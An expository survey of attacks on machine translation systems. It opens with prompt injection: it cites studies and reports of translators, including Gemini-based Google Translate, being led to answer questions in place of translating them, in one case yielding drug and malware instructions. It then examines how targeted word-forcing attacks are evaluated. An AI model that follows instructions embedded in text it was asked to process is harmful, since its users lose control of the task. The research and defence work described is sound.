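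Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested prompt injection on the systems entered in the field's main 2024 competition. The source texts were questions, and the attacks tried to make each system answer the question instead of translating it. Some attacks told the system to answer. Others imitated the end of one task and the start of another, either as plain text or in a format that programs use to exchange data. A language model then judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the share of outputs judged to be answers.

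| Type of system | No attack | Direct instruction | Imitated change of task | The same in a data format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Language models trained further to translate | 6% | 26% | 31% | 10% |
| Commercial online services | 7% | 14% | 32% | 6% |
| Other systems | 6% | 22% | 30% | 13% |

A translator should translate a question that comes without an instruction, not answer it, so the 6% or 7% in the first column is probably mostly the judge's errors. Compared with that baseline, the direct instruction worked often on general models and much less often on commercial services.

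The attacks could also spoil the output without achieving their goal. In the data format, the "other systems" gave an answer 13% of the time, a translation 25% of the time, and neither 62% of the time. Without an attack, they gave neither 32% of the time, since some of these systems were weak to begin with. An untargeted attacker would count all the extra failures as successes.

Standard quality scores can miss this kind of failure. An answer often repeats most of the words in the question, so BLEU may rate it above a good translation that uses different words. Miceli-Barone and Sun therefore added simpler checks, such as whether the output ends in a question mark. They also found that systems that translate better tend to resist the attacks better, but translation quality accounted for only about 14% of the variation between systems.

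Google Translate had this problem in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, users found that after Google moved the service to its Gemini models, it would sometimes answer questions instead of translating them. One user got it to produce instructions for making drugs and malware.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, describes a replication on 7 February 2026 in which one question got an answer instead of a translation in about half the attempts. Several readers who tried it over the following days got only ordinary translations, perhaps because Google serves different models to different devices. Android Authority reported that the behaviour had appeared only in certain languages, that users could switch to an older translation mode, and that Google had not commented.

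These results show that an instruction can change the task, which isn't quite the same as forcing a chosen output, because the attacker doesn't control how the model words its answer. The difference is small if the question has only one sensible answer. In the replication, Google Translate gave the predictable answers "4" to a sum and "Paris" to a question about the capital of France. An instruction to write one particular sentence might work just as well, but neither the competition tests nor the reports about Google measured how often a system would write an exact text on command.

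Anyone who can read the source text can also see such an instruction. But many people use a translator because they can't read the source, like the officers in the "good morning" case.

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many modern models withstand most injected instructions if the developer's own instructions are well written, although the protection varies from model to model. Its concern is with defences that refuse any text in which they detect an injection. Before the model writes anything, *BASIS* uses the model's attention weights to predict whether the text contains an injected instruction and whether the model would obey it. The system refuses only if it predicts both.

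The distinction matters for a translation system because a text that contains an instruction, such as a manual or a news report about prompt injection, still needs translating. Refusing every such text would stop the targeted attacker, but it would also let anyone block a translation by adding a one-sentence instruction.

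## How many of the reported successes are real?

An attack on a translation system can reach its goal without causing a translation error. Suppose an English sentence says a man is working, and the attacker wants the Chinese word for "sleeping" to appear in the translation. If the attack changes "working" to "sleeping", the Chinese word appears and the attack counts as a success under the usual test, even though the system translated the new sentence correctly.

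Removal has the same flaw. An attack meant to remove the Chinese word for "working" from the translation might change "working" to "slept" in the English sentence. The Chinese word then disappears because the English no longer mentions work.

Wu and colleagues, who use these two cases, trace the flaw to how researchers usually test attacks. Researchers compare the translation of the edited sentence with a human translation of the original, assuming that the edit didn't change the meaning. If it did, the comparison isn't fair. Attacks that add noise to speech mostly avoid this problem because the speaker's words are still in the recording.

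### Counting the invalid successes

To find out how common such cases are, Wu and colleagues attacked a transformer on 1,418 English–Chinese news sentences, with one chosen word per sentence. They looked up each chosen word in a bilingual dictionary. They counted a forced word as invalid if the altered English contained one of its dictionary translations and the original did not. They counted a removal as invalid if the edit had taken the word's translation out of the English.

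The last column of the table is the success rate after subtracting invalid cases. Targeted Flips is the attack by Wallace and colleagues, used here only to remove words.

| Goal | Attack | Success | Invalid share | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force a word | TextFooler version | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| Force a word | Seq2Sick | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| Remove a word | Random replacement | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |
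| Remove a word | TextFooler version | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| Remove a word | Targeted Flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |

The subtraction is right only if the invalid share is a percentage of the successes, not of all sentences. It must be, because the attack in the first row succeeds in only 0.85% of sentences and so can't have invalid successes in 25% of them. That attack succeeded in 12 sentences, and 3 of those successes were invalid. Seq2Sick had 839 successes, of which 371 were invalid, leaving 468.

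Random replacement overwrites 30% of the tokens, and its invalid removals amount to 34.5% of all sentences, so it hits the source word about as often as expected by chance.

Without the invalid cases, the TextFooler version still removes words about fifty times as often as it forces them. But the best forcing attack in the table now matches the best removal attack, at 33% each. The large gap between the two goals is therefore clear for an attack that doesn't aim its replacements at the chosen word, but much less clear for one that does.

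### What the dictionary gets wrong

The dictionary can miss invalid cases. Cheng and colleagues write that Seq2Sick doesn't simply put the keyword into the source, but in their published examples this is only literally true, because the attack inserts words with similar meanings. To force "police arrest" into a headline about Boris Yeltsin's illness, it wrote "cops cops" into the article. In other articles it wrote "detectives" and "apprehended". If the dictionary lists "police" but not "cops", the Yeltsin example would be counted as a real success.

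In one of their examples, the attacker wanted the German translation of a sentence about two men jumping on a beach to include "Hund sitzt" (dog sits). The attack replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes" in the English. "Hund" is therefore a correct translation, but "sitzt" is an error, because nobody in the altered English is sitting. A simple label of success or failure doesn't suit such a case very well.

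Checking against the dictionary can also rule out real successes. Many words have several meanings, so the altered English may contain a listed translation of the forced word, but in an unrelated sense, while the forced word appears elsewhere in the Chinese by mistake.

These errors would have to be large to change the conclusion. If a quarter of the 371 flagged cases were real successes, Seq2Sick's corrected rate would be about 40%. If the dictionary had instead missed a quarter of all the invalid cases, the rate would be about 24%.

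Cheng and colleagues did check whether their edits kept the meaning, but their test was weak. They ran a sentiment classifier on 500 of the summarisation texts, and the predicted sentiment changed for only 2.2% of them. Turning "north korea" into "north detectives" in a report on food shortages changes the meaning but wouldn't change the sentiment. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. On one collection of news texts, perplexity rose from 102 to 160 with one keyword and to 352 with two, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the attack keeps the original sentence structure.

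### Rules that protect the source word

Wu and colleagues then designed a stricter test. The attacker picks a word in the English source, and an attack has to meet three conditions:

1. It may change only the other words, so the chosen word stays in the sentence.
2. None of the chosen word's dictionary translations may appear in the output.
3. The altered sentence must still be fluent and meaningful.

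The second condition is needed because the correct translation of a word depends on its context. If the attack changes the words around "working", the system may switch from one correct Chinese translation of it to another, which is not a mistake. The third condition is needed because a word surrounded by gibberish has no clear correct translation.

They took up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs from each news sentence and kept those that the system translated correctly before the attack, which gave 2,263 cases for the transformer. Because the rules don't require a human translation of each sentence, they could also run a larger test with 53,834 cases from web text.

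The human ratings used a sample of 100 sentences on which all the rated attacks had succeeded. Raters judged each altered sentence to be meaningless, mediocre or meaningful.

| Attack | Success, news | Success, larger test | Meaningless | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 10.60% | 8.24% | – | – |
| TextFooler version | 32.79% | – | 13% | 30% |
| Targeted Flips | 34.47% | – | 8% | 26% |
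| Seq2Sick, with its loss reversed | 47.19% | 42.44% | 16% | 21% |
| TWGA | 72.91% | 57.87% | 6% | 34% |

TWGA, the group's own attack, clearly performs best, though the test favors it. Its loss penalizes every dictionary translation of the word. The TextFooler version and Targeted Flips target only the translation the system first used, so they fail whenever the system replaces it with a listed synonym.

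TWGA still led in the larger test, but its success rate fell by 15 points. The web sentences are shorter, averaging 23 words instead of 36, which leaves fewer words to change. Seq2Sick lost only 5 points, but it altered 26% of each sentence instead of 15%.

The success rates don't include the third condition. Wu and colleagues stress that 94% of TWGA's sentences were not meaningless, but raters called only 34% meaningful. If that share held for all its successes, TWGA would meet all three conditions in about 25% of the news cases. This figure is rough because the rated sentences were ones that every attack could break, and those are probably not typical. The raters also judged only whether a sentence made sense, not whether it kept the original's meaning.

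Gaps in the dictionary matter here too, but this time they favour the attacker. If the system uses a correct translation that the dictionary lacks, the test counts the attack as successful. For example, an attack could change "the man is working" to "the clock is working", which may need a different Chinese verb that the dictionary may not list.

### Subtracting is not the same as forbidding

Targeted Flips did better under the stricter rules than the correction suggests. It removed 34.47% of words when it wasn't allowed to change the source word, compared with 14.7% when the invalid cases were simply subtracted.

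The likely reason is that a search stops at its first success. If overwriting the source word is the easiest way to make its translation disappear, the search stops there, even when a valid edit exists. When overwriting is forbidden, the search has to continue. Random replacement doesn't search, so the ban doesn't help it, and its rate fell from 19.4% to 10.60%. The two tests use different words and different definitions of removal, so the comparison is only approximate.

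The same reasoning applies to forced words. Seq2Sick's 33% includes only the valid edits it found while it was allowed to write the answer into the source. It might well have found more if that had not been allowed.

Wu and colleagues didn't try this, because their stricter rules cover only removal. Their 72.91% therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker can validly force a chosen word. A researcher could easily test that by running Seq2Sick again with every dictionary translation of the forced word forbidden in the source.

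### Safeguards in earlier studies

The word flips by Wallace and colleagues already had a similar ban, which covered the English words for the antonym and its synonyms. The flips still worked for at least 77% of sentences on the copies of the commercial systems. This is the best evidence that an attacker with gradients can often force a chosen output validly.

It may not hold for every target word, though. An antonym fits the same place in a sentence as the original word, so it is probably easier to force than a random noun. The ban also has gaps. In the running example, it would block "arrests" and "apprehends", but perhaps not "handcuffs", which could also lead a good translator to write "verhaftet".

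Ebrahimi and colleagues ban edits that spell another vocabulary word. This makes it hard to write the answer into the source, but an attack can still destroy the source word. In their "throwaway" example, no reader could have recovered the German "Wettbewerb" (competition) from the scrambled letters, so the system is hardly at fault for losing "competition", although "throwaway" is still wrong.

Their other example, in which "feminist" became "ruin", is more convincing. The altered German word was "FbeminisMin", which a German reader would probably still recognise as "Feministin". Neither attack would count under Wu and colleagues' rules, because both change the source word. That is too strict for misspellings, which a fair test would have to judge by whether people can still read the word.

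### Weighing the damage on both sides

A more general approach compares how much meaning the attack destroys in the output with how much it destroys in the input. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed this for untargeted attacks. They point out that without it, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid alteration of "he's very adversarial".

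They write s for the similarity between the original and the altered source, from 0 to 1, and d for the share of its quality that the translation loses:

d = (old score − new score) / old score,

where both scores measure similarity to a human reference translation, and d is 0 if the translation improves. The attack succeeds if

s + d > 1.

This is the same as d > 1 − s, so the translation has to lose a larger share of its score than the source lost in similarity. If an edit leaves the source 90% similar and the translation loses 30% of its score, the sum is 1.2 and the attack succeeds. If an edit changes the source by 30% and the system translates the new sentence faithfully, the translation's score against the old reference also falls by about 30%. The sum is then about 1, so the edit doesn't count as a successful attack.

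Michel and colleagues measured similarity with chrF, which compares short runs of characters and agreed better with human ratings than BLEU did. They attacked 12 models that translate French, German and Czech into English, replacing three words per sentence. Unrestricted replacement averaged 0.93 to 1.01. Restricting each replacement to the ten nearest words in the embedding space didn't help, with averages of 0.91 to 0.98. Near neighbours aren't always synonyms, and in one example the French for "why" became "interrogate". Only swapping letters inside words consistently averaged above 1, at 1.03 to 1.10.

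However, character overlap is a crude measure of meaning. In one example listed as a failure, two French typos made the system drop "July" from "This was in July 1969". The automatic score did not fall, because the new output began with "This is", as the reference did. For an attacker who wanted to remove the month, the attack would have succeeded. More recent similarity scores also have problems. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla text classifiers, warns that its score can overrate very short texts and that people still need to check the results.

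Adding the two numbers also assumes that they are on the same scale, which isn't true across languages. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) compared the same two news sentences in several languages. The chrF similarity between the two sentences was 0.61 in English and 0.65 in German, but 0.13 in Chinese. The researchers therefore converted all scores to an English scale. Without the conversion, attacks appeared to succeed more often than they did.

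They then applied the criterion sentence by sentence, using the same 1,418 English sentences as Wu and colleagues and eight translation systems. A gradient-free version of Seq2Sick, designed only to reduce overlap with the original translation, passed in 30% to 34% of cases. Their own attack, which picks from a large set of paraphrases, passed in about 65%. In one of its successes, a stray "'s" in a sentence about readers criticising The Times led to a German translation that means "The Times is an American actress", an error that the change to the input doesn't justify.

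The plain sum is of little use for a targeted attack. Changing "helps" to "arrests" alters one word of the English and one word of the German, so it scores about 1. A valid attack that changes some other English word and still produces "verhaftet" also alters one word on each side and gets about the same score. Michel and colleagues suggest basing the output score on whether the keyword appears and the source score on whether the keyword's translation is absent. If each score is 0 or 1, an attack that forces "sleeping" into the output would get 1 + 0 and fail when the English word is also in the source, while a valid attack would get 1 + 1. They didn't test this, but Wu and colleagues later made a similar check with a dictionary.

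### Translating back

Another way to avoid blaming the system for a changed source is to let the meaning change, then translate the altered sentence into the other language and back. A large loss of meaning in the round trip suggests a mistranslation. An attack that writes "sleeping" into the source would fail this test without any dictionary, because the word would come back as "sleeping".

However, the back-translation may introduce the error. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, describe an attack that changed "huge" to "light" in a Chinese sentence. The system under attack translated the new sentence well, but the second system translated it back badly. They therefore add a second round trip that starts from the translation. They count an example only if the first round trip loses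 a lot and the second loses little, which suggests that the back-translation system works properly on that sentence.

In the English–French experiment, the round-trip test threw out about 10% of the examples as fake. It can also throw out real ones, because the system under attack takes part in both trips. The test is also too coarse to detect a single forced word. For English–German, it required the round-trip BLEU score to fall by more than half, which one wrong verb in a long sentence wouldn't cause.

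### A rescue package becomes a rescue programme

Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on the test used. In the rescue-package sentence from the experiments by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, Seq2Sick got "programmes" into the French by replacing "package" with "Programs". This success is invalid under the dictionary test, and the ban used by Wallace and colleagues would have blocked the edit.

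The attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues passes both checks, because it changed only "bureaucracy", to a cut-off "workforce". But the old "plan de sauvetage" and the new "programme de sauvetage" would mean much the same to a French reader. The only real change of meaning in the French is that the money would be spent on additional workforce, which is what the altered English says.

So a forced word can be valid and still do no harm. This is especially likely when the target is the model's second-ranked word, which is often a synonym of the first. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report a 76.13% success rate for second-ranked French words, but some of those successes may be paraphrases.

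Their results for "guerre" have the opposite weakness. "War" is rarely a synonym of anything in the original sentence, so the forced word is usually a real change, but the attack may have produced it by putting "war" in the English sentence. The 99.29% success rate for "guerre" is therefore an upper limit on the share of valid successes, which nobody has published. Wu and colleagues left this attack out of their tests because its loss didn't suit their rules.
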